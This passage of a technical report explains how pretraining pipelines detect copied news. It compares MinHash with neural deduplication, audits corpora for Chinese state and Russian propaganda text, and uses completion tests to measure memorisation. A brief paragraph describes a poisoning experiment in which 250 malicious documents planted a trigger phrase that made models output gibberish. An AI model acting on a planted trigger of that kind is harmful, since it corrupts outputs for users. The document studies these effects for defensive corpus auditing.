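Testing these calculations of what MinHash should miss requires a collection in which all the copies are known. Silcock and colleagues built one in 2022, NEWS-COPY, from the historical front pages described earlier. News goes out of date quickly, so newspapers printed the same agency story within a few days of each other. Annotators could therefore check every article from a chosen day against the others. They treated two articles as duplicates if both came from the same original, however heavily a newspaper had cut it. Separate reports on the same event did not count, nor did versions updated with breaking news. The dataset has 27,210 articles and 122,876 duplicate pairs.

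The average Jaccard similarity of duplicates in the test set, measured with five-word shingles, was only 0.23, and 19% of the pairs had no sequence of ten words in common. With the FineWeb settings, MinHash would match a pair with a similarity of 0.23 about once in 9,000 attempts. Much of the difference between the duplicates comes from errors in converting scanned pages to text, which web articles rarely have, so MinHash should do better on the web than on this test set.

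Silcock and colleagues compared MinHash with two neural methods. The first uses a language model, trained on labelled pairs, to turn each article into a list of numbers, so that copies get similar lists and other articles get different ones. It then links articles with similar lists and removes links that seem to join unrelated groups. The second method adds a slower model that processes two candidate articles together. *RETSim* (2023) later tested another neural model and its own version of MinHash on the same articles. The scores below measure agreement with the annotators' clusters, where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

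| Method | Tested by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MinHash | Silcock and colleagues | 73.7 |
| Full count of shared word sequences | Silcock and colleagues | 75.0 |
| MinHash, different settings | *RETSim* | 78.3 |
| RETSim, version for partial duplicates | *RETSim* | 83.1 |
| Neural model | Silcock and colleagues | 91.5 |
| Neural model with second check | Silcock and colleagues | 93.7 |

MinHash did better with different settings, so the original comparison somewhat exaggerated the gap. Silcock and colleagues' model also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of articles used in the test. Neural models do not automatically handle cuts well. The RETSim version for ordinary near-duplicates scored only 70.4 and did worse than MinHash when one text was more than about 1.5 times as long as the other.

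Later work on historical newspapers supports the neural approach. *American Stories* (2023) also found that it performed much better than MinHash or a search for shared word sequences. *A Massive Scale Semantic Similarity Dataset of Historical English* (2023) used the same model to group reprinted articles, then discarded any cluster of more than 50 articles that contained more than five different dates, since a real agency story would not keep reappearing for so long.

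Silcock and colleagues also ran both kinds of method on about 13 million modern news articles from C4. The neural model clustered 902,019 articles, while MinHash clustered only 81,994. Part of this elevenfold difference comes from the strict MinHash settings, which they chose because the settings from the newspaper test produced many false matches. When they checked 50 of the clusters that only the neural model found, 20% were wrong, often because one article was an update of the other. Merging updates is a particular problem for accuracy because the update may contain a correction.

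The neural method is slower than MinHash but can still be practical for large collections. It took 11 hours and 45 minutes on one graphics card to process 10 million articles, while MinHash took 3 hours and 40 minutes, mostly on an ordinary processor. At the same speed, one card would take about 49 days to convert the 1.357 billion CC-News articles mentioned earlier into lists of numbers. Comparing every pair would take years, because the work grows with the square of the number of articles, but a builder could avoid this by comparing only articles published within a few days of each other.

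### Why splitting a corpus hides copies

Comparing whole documents misses a news agency story that makes up only part of a longer page, such as a live blog. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition of this kind remains by counting how often each line and sentence occurred in a corpus already deduplicated with MinHash. Repeated lines still made up 45.8% of the text, and repeated sentences 57.1%.

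Only some of this repeated text is copied writing. The researchers inspected samples and found that the most frequent passages were mainly menus, copyright notices and other templates. Passages with few copies were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted text. Copied news is therefore probably mostly among the lines that occurred two to four times, which made up 21.8% of the corpus, or in the somewhat larger clusters above them.

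Suffix arrays can find such passages, but one array for an entire web corpus would be too expensive. Builders therefore split the corpus into parts, or *shards*, and search each shard separately, so the tool never compares copies in different shards. Wang and colleagues worked out the consequences for a tool that deletes a passage wherever it finds two or more copies in the same shard. Suppose that C copies of a passage fall at random into N shards. A given copy survives only if each of the other C − 1 copies lands in a different shard from it, which happens with probability

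(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1).

Applied to a passage with two copies and to one that appears on all 40 pages of the example, the formula gives these averages:

| Number of shards | Survivors out of 2 copies | Survivors out of 40 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 38.5 |

With 100 shards, the tool would miss 99% of passages that have exactly two copies. Most of the clusters that Metales and colleagues found in news spanned just two outlets. With 10 shards, the tool would often delete the widely copied passage from every page. Builders usually choose the number of shards based on computer memory, but it also determines how often a model sees a story. The formula also assumes that pages are assigned to shards at random. If a builder sorted pages into shards by host, the tool would never compare copies from different hosts, whereas sorting by publication date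 would put most copies of a news story in the same shard.

FineWeb's builders deduplicated each snapshot separately, so they never compared a newspaper's copy of an article in one snapshot with a portal's copy in the next.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by cutting documents at paragraph, line and sentence boundaries, hashing each piece and counting the hashes across the whole corpus. This requires the boundaries to match. If a newspaper runs two paragraphs together or adds "(AP)" to the first sentence, the affected pieces no longer match. *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (2025) describes methods that apply MinHash to passages inside longer documents and can tolerate such edits.

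Wang et al. and Arakelyan et al. both replace numbers with a placeholder or zeros before comparing texts. This is sensible for web templates that differ only in a date or price, but in news it hides one of the most common kinds of error. If one site prints 12 deaths and another prints 72 in otherwise identical stories, the comparison will not detect the difference.

### How much depends on the collection and the tool

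Arakelyan and colleagues were unusually well placed to study duplication because one of them had collected articles from Armenian news sites for 15 years. They ran MinHash with 14 buckets of 8 hashes, as in FineWeb, and describe the resulting similarity threshold of about 0.72 as deliberately low for news. Exact hashing and MinHash together removed 22.4% of 5.8 million documents, but only 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler.

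They conclude that the high rate is a property of Armenian news and not of their software. The comparison makes a software fault unlikely, but it doesn't show how much of the rate is due to the habits of Armenian newsrooms and how much to the choice of sites, since a copy counts only if the collection also contains the article it matches. The true Armenian rate is probably higher than 22.4%, because these settings, like FineWeb's, would miss a story cut to half its length.

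The researchers repeated the deduplication with NeMo Curator, a separate tool that used the same number of buckets but 30-character shingles instead of five-word ones. It marked 23.5% of the full corpus for removal, close to the 22.4% marked by their own tool. On a sample of 100,000 documents, the two tools agreed on whether to keep or remove 99.2% of them, but NeMo Curator reproduced only 71.9% of the clusters exactly.

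The first of these percentages is weak evidence of agreement because a small sample rarely contains both copies of a document, so both tools keep nearly everything. In another sample of 57,801 documents, a third tool found only 449 duplicates, or 0.8%. If the larger sample was similar, a tool that removed nothing would also have agreed on about 99% of documents.

The 71.9% matters more for counting how many hosts carried a story. Clusters that both tools found had a median similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.62 for those that only one found. Near the threshold, whether a pair matches depends largely on chance, and stories with moderate cuts are likely to fall there. A count of copies based on one tool's clusters can therefore be wrong even if the total amount of text removed is about right.

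### Copies left in finished corpora

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) looked for missed duplicates in corpora that developers had used for training. They searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data for documents similar to 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia suits this search because many sites rehost its articles and its edit history dates each version.

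The corpora still contained copies that their builders had tried to remove. RefinedWeb excluded Wikipedia's own web address, but Cheng and colleagues found Wikipedia text in it from other hosts. C4's builders tried to delete repeated three-sentence passages, yet two documents that differed only in spacing both survived. RedPajama, another open corpus, contained exact duplicates even though its builders had removed repeated paragraphs. Other surviving copies differed only in their citation numbers. These examples don't show how often removal failed.

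The leftover copies seem to have affected the models. RedPajama included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the corpus were older versions, mostly from general web crawls. When Cheng and colleagues tested how well the RedPajama model predicted each month's version of the articles, it did best on versions from around mid-2019. Similarly, if an agency corrects its own page but copies elsewhere keep the error, adding the corrected page to a corpus may not outweigh the old copies.

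A copy does not have to be exact to reinforce what a model learns. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted artificial passages into a model's training data, then tested how well they could detect that the model had seen each passage. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. Ten exact copies of a passage scored 0.90. Ten copies with four tokens changed in each scored 0.87, and ten with about a third of the tokens changed scored 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy. Changing just four or eight tokens was enough to evade a search for long identical passages. The experiment measured memory for wording, so it does not show that a model believes the repeated claims.

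### Rewrites and translations

MinHash detects most lightly edited copies but misses rewritten ones. The detector that Metales and colleagues used linked 92% of edited reprints to their originals, and the median similarity of these pairs was 0.81. It linked none of the rewritten versions, whose median similarity was 0.04 even though they kept 75% of the original length. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would be impractical, because a search at 0.04 would also return a great many unrelated articles. Rewrites have probably become more common since the articles in the study were published, because AI models have made stories very easy to rewrite.

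*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how one developer removed duplicates from its later training data, warns that paraphrases, translations and short texts inside long documents can all have low similarity. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that MinHash cannot match a clean transcription of a 19th-century Polish book with a computer-read scan of another edition, because the two share too little exact wording.

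Translations usually escape even earlier, because many pipelines never compare documents in different languages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) ran MinHash on each language separately, as did *The Nordic Pile* (2023). An agency story in English, French and Swedish therefore counts as three unrelated documents. Neural methods can handle at least some of the rewording caused by translation. Silcock and colleagues' model found many duplicate patents in C4 that differed partly because of machine translation into English, and only 4% of the clusters they checked were wrong.

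A neural model that compared only meaning would make the opposite error and treat independent reports as copies. Two reporters who attend the same press conference will write articles with the same facts and quotations. A site that rewrites a news agency's account will also match it on both, but its article isn't a separate report. In the NEWS-COPY test, a general-purpose model of sentence meaning scored 70, below MinHash, until Silcock and colleagues trained it to recognise copies. Even the trained model sometimes merged separate articles about the same event, or articles that shared a quotation. To tell a rewrite from an independent report, a builder would need other evidence, such as publication times, a credit to the agency, or a shared mistake like a misspelled name.

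## Auditing a corpus for copied text and its origin

Deduplication tools compare the documents in a corpus with one another, without needing information about who wrote them. To estimate how much of a corpus comes from a particular writer or institution, an auditor can collect as much of their known output as possible, as a *reference set*, and search the whole corpus for matching text. This finds copies that a search by web address would miss, but it works only for text that somebody has already identified as theirs.

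In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a corpus for copies of text that the Chinese state had written or selected. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* instead identifies state media by outlet, which leaves out copies on other sites.

### Two collections of state text

Chinese newspapers sometimes print scripted articles, which a central state body has written and directed them to publish. In *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025), Waight, Yuan and colleagues searched for scripted articles among about 10 million that party and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. They classified 530,694 as scripted. The label is a prediction, so some of these may be ordinary journalism. The state is the originating source of the rest, which the newspapers only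 host.

The second collection contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The technology company Alibaba developed it, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department. Articles on the app have official approval, but the state did not necessarily write them. After the researchers removed duplicates and cleaned the text, the two collections had 621,827 articles in total.

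Neither collection covers most of the news that the Chinese state influences less directly, so Waight and colleagues expect their count of state text to be too low.

### Searching by text instead of address

The researchers searched the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus that combines several older collections of Common Crawl pages. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so software first split each document into words. It then grouped the words into overlapping five-word sequences, like the shingles that MinHash uses.

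They compared documents by *cosine similarity*. If no sequence repeats within a document, the cosine similarity of two documents with sequence sets A and B is

|A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|).

For two documents of equal length, similarity is the share of each document's sequences that also occur in the other. A CulturaX document counted as a match if its similarity to any article in the reference sets was at least 0.2.

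This test is much looser than the ones builders use for deduplication. The table shows the results for the invented example's 400-word agency story, which has 396 sequences.

| Page compared with the agency's story | Shared sequences | Jaccard similarity | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 words only | 196 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Whole story inside a 2,000-word page | 396 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
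| 100-word quotation in a 400-word article | 96 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 50-word quotation in a 400-word article | 46 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The first three pages would pass the 0.2 threshold, while MinHash with FineWeb's settings would nearly always miss all four. A loose test suits an audit, which only has to find the pages. It would be a poor rule for deleting them, because it treats an article that quotes a quarter of a story like a copy of it.

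Waight and colleagues chose the threshold after two research assistants had read a sample of document pairs and judged whether the shared wording showed copying or could have come from common expressions. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Both figures rose at higher similarities. The sample included only scripted news, so it's an assumption that the threshold works as well for the app's articles.

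This check also counted two documents as copied when both had taken their wording from a third, so a match does not establish who wrote a passage first. To find that out, an auditor would need other evidence, such as publication dates.

### What the search found

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Some of these matches are false, but about 2.65 million would be true even if all 3.1 million fell in the lowest similarity band and the stricter assistant was right.

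The rate depended strongly on the subject. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. For terms connected with political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. The highest was for plenums, the formal meetings of the party's Central Committee. The state's text makes up a large part of what a model could read in Chinese about some political subjects, but a builder who looked only at the overall rate could easily dismiss it as too rare to matter.

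Most of the matching documents are not reprints, and many are web pages that combine several items and share only some passages with state text. The researchers think more of the matches probably come from the spread of standard official wording than from copying scripted articles. The spread of this wording may also explain part of the high rate for plenums. A document counted as being about a plenum only if it contained the Chinese terms for "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session", and a document with all three is likely to contain other official phrases too.

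The 3.1 million documents are therefore best understood as pages that contain state wording. Nobody has counted how many contain a complete scripted article.

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an essay for general readers by the same researchers in Good Authority, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common in a typical training set than Chinese Wikipedia. This is misleading because it counts state text on any host but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. In the paper's supplement, the researchers made a fairer comparison by searching CulturaX in the same way for matches to 745,640 Wikipedia articles. They found matches in 0.13% of documents, which makes matches to state text about 12 times as common as matches to Wikipedia.

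### Why a list of websites would miss most of this text

Corpus builders often remove unwanted text with a blocklist of websites. To estimate how many matching documents came from obvious sources, Waight and colleagues listed 3,383 Chinese news websites from a commercial database and added government addresses. Only 12.2% of the matches came from these sites. The true share may be somewhat higher because the list was probably incomplete.

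The same sites supplied 7.64% of all Chinese documents. Documents that both matched and came from these sites made up about 0.2% of the corpus (12.2% of 1.64%), so blocking all the sites would remove about 37 other documents for every matching one and still leave 88% of the matches in place. Some of those other documents would no doubt contain state-controlled news missing from the reference sets, but others would be ordinary local reporting.

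Blocking only the ten hosts with the most matches would remove even fewer, 21,393 or 0.7% of the total. Six of the ten belonged to the party, the government or other state bodies, and one was the news site of an internet company. The other three were the websites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. It is unclear how state text got onto these three, and few people would have thought to put them on a blocklist.

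Two of the five collections in CulturaX lack reliable web addresses, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a companion page to the paper. They contain about 48 million documents, a quarter of the Chinese total. A blocklist cannot remove any of these documents, but a text search still works.

Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, built a corpus for 34 European languages and used a blocklist to exclude sites connected with Russian state propaganda, including outlets under European Union sanctions. They still found Russian text with strong anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining data. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

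Filtering by topic can catch propaganda on sites that nobody has listed, but it also deletes accurate reporting on the same topics. Bergmanis and colleagues don't report how much of the problematic text originally came from the sites they blocked. They could have measured this by comparing the text with articles from those sites, and might then have been able to delete less.

### Testing what a finished model can complete

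The companies behind the best-known commercial models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. They can instead run a *completion test*, in which they give a model the beginning of a known text and compare its continuation with the original. A close match suggests that the training data included the text or something very like it.

Waight and colleagues ran this test on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest of which was GPT-4o. They used a statistical method to select 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state collections and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. They then calculated the *edit distance*, the number of characters they would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's continuation into the real one, and divided it by the length of the longer text. They counted a phrase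 as memorised if the result was below 0.4.

The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other web phrases. The test was fairly lenient, allowing nearly 40% of the characters to differ. With a stricter limit of 20%, the rate fell by about half.

The researchers found little sign that the state phrases were simply easier to guess. They looked up the first half of each phrase in a sample of about 9.5 million web documents. The sample contained only one continuation for 44% of the ordinary phrases but for just 6.47% of the state phrases, so in principle the state phrases should have been harder to complete.

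The researchers chose common phrases rather than a random sample of state text, because models are more likely to memorise text that they see often. A rate of 10% therefore does not mean that a model has memorised 10% of Chinese state media. Several of the completed phrases were slogans about Xi Jinping's political thought, which a model could have learned from a newspaper, a government notice or a critic who quoted them.

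A second test used longer passages. The researchers took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on a single day, chose three consecutive sentences from each and gave the models the first half. The models produced 50 successful completions, covering 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of them, a success rate of 0.4% across the 6,499 passages. Some of the 50 are weak evidence that a model had seen the text, such as completions of official telegrams of condolence, whose wording hardly changes from one disaster to the next. Others are hard to explain unless the model had seen the text. For example, Claude 3 Opus exactly reproduced the second half of a passage from a speech about the legal system.

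Even when a model completes an article exactly, the completion does not show which site the text came from. With at least 30 newspapers printing the same article, the model could have learned it from any of them, or from a site that copied one of them.

The test also misses most of the text a model was trained on. Bergmanis and colleagues tried a version of it on their own model, using 965 documents from its training data. They gave the model the first half of each document, and only 51 of its continuations resembled the second half closely enough to investigate. Of these, 42 were translations, computer code or mathematics, where close matches are easier to produce. The other nine included an Estonian medical text that occurred several times in the corpus, some short texts that only shared the original's subject, and two web documents for which the model had reproduced the page template but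 not the content.

A model's failure to complete a text is very weak evidence that the text was missing from its training data. A successful completion is much stronger evidence that the text was present, provided that the text is long, specific and not a standard formula. But a model is more likely to complete a text that has many copies, so completion tests tend to find the most widely republished stories.

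The researchers later repeated the phrase test on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models completed more phrases. This fits earlier research on model size, but the change over time is hard to measure because the test also changed. The newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without comment, and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The new scoring method also looks for the best match anywhere in the answer, and a longer answer gives it more chances to find one.

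### Training a model on scripted news

Completion tests can indicate that a model was trained on a text, but not whether the text changed its answers. To study this, Waight and colleagues continued training Llama 2 13B, an openly available model. Its original training data included very little Chinese text, and so probably almost no Chinese state media.

They trained separate copies of the model on three sets of Chinese documents:

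| Training set | How the researchers matched it to the scripted news |
|---|---|
| Scripted news articles | (the set under study) |
| Other articles from state-controlled media | Broad topic, year and length |
| Web text from CulturaX with little or no overlap with state text | Length |

The second set helps separate the effect of the scripts from the effect of Chinese news in general, and the third helps separate it from the effect of Chinese text in general. The researchers saved a version of each model after every 6,400 documents and gave each saved version the same short training in answering questions, mostly in English. They then asked it 144 political questions about China, in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a model without the extra Chinese text.

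After 6,400 scripted documents, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 training examples, the model trained with ordinary web text still answered yes, while the one trained with scripted news answered that China was a democracy.

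The 80% figure measures how often the answers changed direction, so a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete reversal. The result also held for Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. The effect was weaker when the researchers translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, which suggests that later stages of training can reduce it.

The experiment probably overstates the effect the same documents would have in ordinary pretraining. The state text came last in training, and recent text tends to influence models more. The training data also included little other Chinese text to offset it. A commercial model is trained on such documents mixed with billions of others, and then goes through much more training before release.

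The researchers also did not test the effect of copying, since they changed what kind of text the model read but not the number of copies or the hosts. They suggest that state text may be easy for models to learn because it expresses key ideas in very consistent wording. Copying adds to that consistency, so a useful next step would be to train one model on many copies of a few scripts and another on the same number of different scripts.

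### How far the evidence reaches commercial models

The researchers also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English and compared the answers. Nine research assistants judged pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each had come from. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then tested models on 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

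This is what we would expect if state media had influenced the models, but there are other possible explanations. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China for reasons unrelated to the scripts. Censorship could have the same effect by removing criticism, even if no model was trained on a scripted article. Companies may also train their models less thoroughly in some languages. Good Authority acknowledges that none of the studies can prove the claim on its own, and that there is no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence the models.

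The public corpus contains a lot of text with Chinese state wording, and such text can shift the answers of a small open model. The commercial models were very likely trained on some of it too, but how much of their behaviour it explains is unknown. The only direct way to find out would be to train the same model with and without the text, which was too expensive for the researchers to do with a large model.

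### Searching Common Crawl by address

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) describes an audit that started from known websites instead of known text. DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for pages from several propaganda operations, then ran completion tests on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. A base model hasn't been further trained as a chatbot, so it is easier to get a plain continuation of a text from it.

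| Material | What DFRLab found in Common Crawl | Result of the completion test |
|---|---|---|
| English site of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | No useful test possible, as most pages are newer than the model's data |
| An article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A news site of Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No reproduction found |
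| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | No article text in the pages checked | No reproduction found |
| A press release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster | No count given | Almost word for word |

Common Crawl had saved many of the Glassbridge network's pages, but when DFRLab opened several of the saved copies, the articles were missing. The sites load their text with a script, and the crawler does not run scripts. An auditor who counted only addresses would have greatly overestimated how much of this material a model could read.

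DFRLab concludes from its audit that training data "has already been compromised", and that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers about subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The growth is striking, since Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the English Pravda site in November 2024. But 40,000 pages would be only about 0.002% of a single snapshot of two billion pages, and DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from them. Developers also may not have trained on the pages in the crawl, because most pages do not survive filtering and deduplication.

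Text that makes up a small share of a whole crawl can still make up a large share of its material on a narrow subject, as the Chinese keyword rates show. The audit would therefore be more informative if it reported the Pravda network's share of all pages about a particular event in Ukraine, for example. It would also need to search for the network's text itself, because a search by address misses copies on other hosts.

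DFRLab argues that a few pages may be enough to influence a model, citing a 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents compromised models with up to 13 billion parameters. Those documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain trigger phrase, and nothing else in the training data contradicted them. Other reports on a war can contradict a false claim about it, so the number 250 doesn't apply to such claims.

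DFRLab also argues that the only remedy for harmful text in a model's training data is to retrain the model from scratch. This may be true if the aim is to remove every trace of the text. But further training can change a model's answers, as it did for Llama 2 after only 6,400 additional documents.

### Which copy did the model learn from?

DFRLab's strongest case is an RT article that repeated a false Kremlin claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the article almost word for word from its opening sentence, which is good evidence that the text was in Meta's training data. DFRLab thinks the model probably memorised the article because Common Crawl had saved it so often.

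It is at least as plausible that the model learned the article from copies on other websites. Developers usually keep only one capture of each web address, and DFRLab notes that Meta removes duplicates before training. If the 17 captures were of the same page, they may have ended up as a single document, and models rarely memorise long texts that appear only once in their training data. DFRLab does not report a search for copies elsewhere. If they exist, a model whose developer had blocked RT's own site could have reproduced the article just as well.

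The model's completion of the press release is likewise evidence that the text reached the model, but not that it came through Glassbridge. CGTN issued the release in March 2023 to publicise a documentary about the Iraq War. DFRLab treats the completion as a sign that material from Glassbridge sites reaches models, but its own illustration shows the release on PR Newswire, a large commercial distribution service. The model could have learned the text there or from any of the news sites that republish such releases.

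DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result to mean that the operation "has made little progress in compromising LLMs". Meta's filters may have excluded its pages, but the model could also have been trained on them without memorising them. In the test by Bergmanis and colleagues, about 95% of documents that were definitely in the training data produced no close match.

An auditor could distinguish between some of these explanations with little effort. They could first search the crawl for the article's text on every host, then run the completion test on a larger set of RT articles, some with many copies elsewhere and some with none. If the model completed only the widely copied ones, the copies would be the likely cause. The auditor could also include articles published after the model's training data ends, to measure how often a test succeeds by chance.

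### Planted articles among ordinary news

Whole websites can also consist mainly of copied text that hides a small amount of propaganda. *PAPERWALL* (2024), a report by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes at least 123 websites that posed as local news outlets in 30 countries and traces them to a public relations firm in Shenzhen, China.

Most of what the sites published was harmless. They copied local news word for word from real outlets and added large numbers of commercial press releases, many about cryptocurrencies. They also published articles from Chinese state media, conspiracy theories about the United States and anonymous attacks on critics of the Chinese government. One attack on the virologist Li-Meng Yan appeared on every active site in the network.

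This is an extreme case of the problem with rating whole websites. A model or human rater checking a random sample of pages would find mostly accurate news, because real journalists wrote it. Most quality filters would not reject the pages either.

A blocklist would work better here than it did for Chinese state text, since one operator runs all the sites and the original news articles are available elsewhere. It would still miss some of the planted text, because similar attacks on Yan appeared on blogging platforms and on websites that Citizen Lab could not link to the network. A builder could search every host for the known attacks, which might also reveal more sites in the network.

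An audit has to examine the crawl snapshot that went into the corpus. The operators routinely deleted the attacks later, so the live sites would give too favourable an impression. The snapshot may still contain the deleted articles, or may lack them if the crawler arrived after the deletion.

Citizen Lab did not look at training data, and no one seems to have measured how many PAPERWALL pages are in any corpus. The sites had hardly any readers, with about 50 visitors a day for some of the busier ones. This suggests they had little influence on people, but a crawler can still collect their pages.

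Much of the evidence that exposed the network was in the pages' code rather than their text. A copied article on a supposed French news site loaded its picture from the server of Le Parisien, the newspaper that had published the original. A few author names recurred across most of the network. Two of the oldest sites shared an advertising account number with the Shenzhen firm's own website. Text extraction normally removes these details, so a corpus builder who wants to trace copied pages to their origin needs to check the raw crawl files before discarding them.

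## Choosing which copy to keep and how often to repeat it

A builder who can detect copies in a corpus still has to decide whether to compare pages only within each crawl snapshot or across all snapshots, which page to keep from each duplicate cluster, and whether to train the model on that page once or several times. Builders usually decide by training small models on different versions of the corpus and comparing their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. These decisions also affect whether a model can distinguish careful publishers from careless ones, which the benchmarks don't measure.

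### Within each snapshot or across all of them

When Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, they expected that removing more duplicates would produce a better model. They started with about 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots and ran MinHash across all of them, from newest to oldest, which left 4 trillion tokens. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text because newer snapshots contained the same pages. Yet models trained on a 350-billion-token sample of the result did little better than models trained on data with no duplicates removed, and much worse than models trained on RefinedWeb.

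To find out why, the researchers took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that global deduplication had kept and another on the text it had deleted. The deleted text came to about 460 billion tokens, or 171 billion after they removed duplicates within the snapshot. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The kept pages contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted text.

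They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. Models trained on a sample of this version matched models trained on RefinedWeb. The paper plots the scores but does not print the values.

Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages that appear in every snapshot. Reducing clusters of fewer than about 100 pages to one page may do harm. A useful page that stays online for years will appear in many snapshots, while a junk page may appear in only one. Global deduplication cuts the useful page to one copy and leaves the junk page alone, so junk makes up a larger share of what remains.

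This explanation fits the 2013 experiment, but the comparison is weak evidence about copies on different hosts. The researchers also tried keeping only one page per web address in the 20-trillion-token version. This removed 71.5% of the tokens and also lowered the scores, even though it left copies on other hosts in place because their addresses differ. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from deleting repeated captures of the same page. A builder could keep those captures and still remove copies on other hosts.

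The test models were also trained on too little of the corpus to show what heavy repetition does. A sample of 350 billion tokens is 1.75% of 20 trillion, so a page with 100 copies in the corpus would appear in the sample about twice on average, compared with 100 times in training on the full corpus.

Deduplicating each snapshot separately means choosing which copy of a news story to keep once per snapshot. Suppose the crawler visits all 40 pages of the invented example in each of five snapshots. Global deduplication would keep one page from the cluster of 28 full-length versions, and there is a 14% chance that this page would be one of the four partisan ones. Separate deduplication would keep five pages, possibly from different hosts, which raises the chance of keeping at least one partisan page to 54%. But the chance that all five are partisan, leaving no unaltered full-length version, is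 only about 1 in 17,000.

### Using copy counts to set repetition

FineWeb2 is a later corpus that covers more than 1,000 languages other than English. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each language across all snapshots but recorded how many pages each cluster had contained. They could then choose which surviving pages to repeat, a step they call *rehydration*.

They based the number of repeats on their quality filters, which remove pages with too few common words, too much internal repetition or badly formed lines. They calculated the share of pages the filters removed at each cluster size and treated a high share as a sign of poor quality. In French, the filters removed an above-average share of pages with no copies and of pages with very many, especially the most-copied 0.1%. Most other languages they checked showed the same U-shaped pattern, though its position shifted with the size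 of the corpus. The results also agreed closely with the scores of models trained on different ranges of cluster sizes.

The cluster size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, meaning that the model reads those pages ten times. Any size with a removal rate above the overall one gets a weight of 1. Sizes in between get intermediate weights. If *g* is the overall removal rate, *r* the rate for a given size and *m* the lowest rate for any size, a straight line between the two extremes gives

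weight = 1 + 9 × (*g* − *r*) / (*g* − *m*).

For example, if the filters remove 50% of all pages but only 30% of pages at the best cluster size, a cluster size with a 40% removal rate gets a weight of 5.5.

TxT360, an earlier English corpus, used fixed weights instead:

| Pages in the cluster | Times the model reads the surviving page |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| 6 to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
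| More than 1,000 | 10 |

*TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) reports that this recipe produced a corpus of over 15 trillion tokens that outperformed FineWeb on several measures. How well the team's test examined repetition depends on whether they sampled pages before or after applying the weights, which egor-pakhomov asked about in *Upsampling experiment details*. If they drew 1.5 trillion tokens from the finished corpus, a page with a weight of 5 would appear only about once in every two samples. If they drew half a trillion tokens first and then applied the weights, the model would read each such page in the sample five times.

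FineWeb2 objects to these weights. The weights depend on corpus size, because a smaller corpus has smaller clusters, so they may not suit other languages. They also repeat the most-copied pages most, although such pages are generally worse than average and should appear less often in training.

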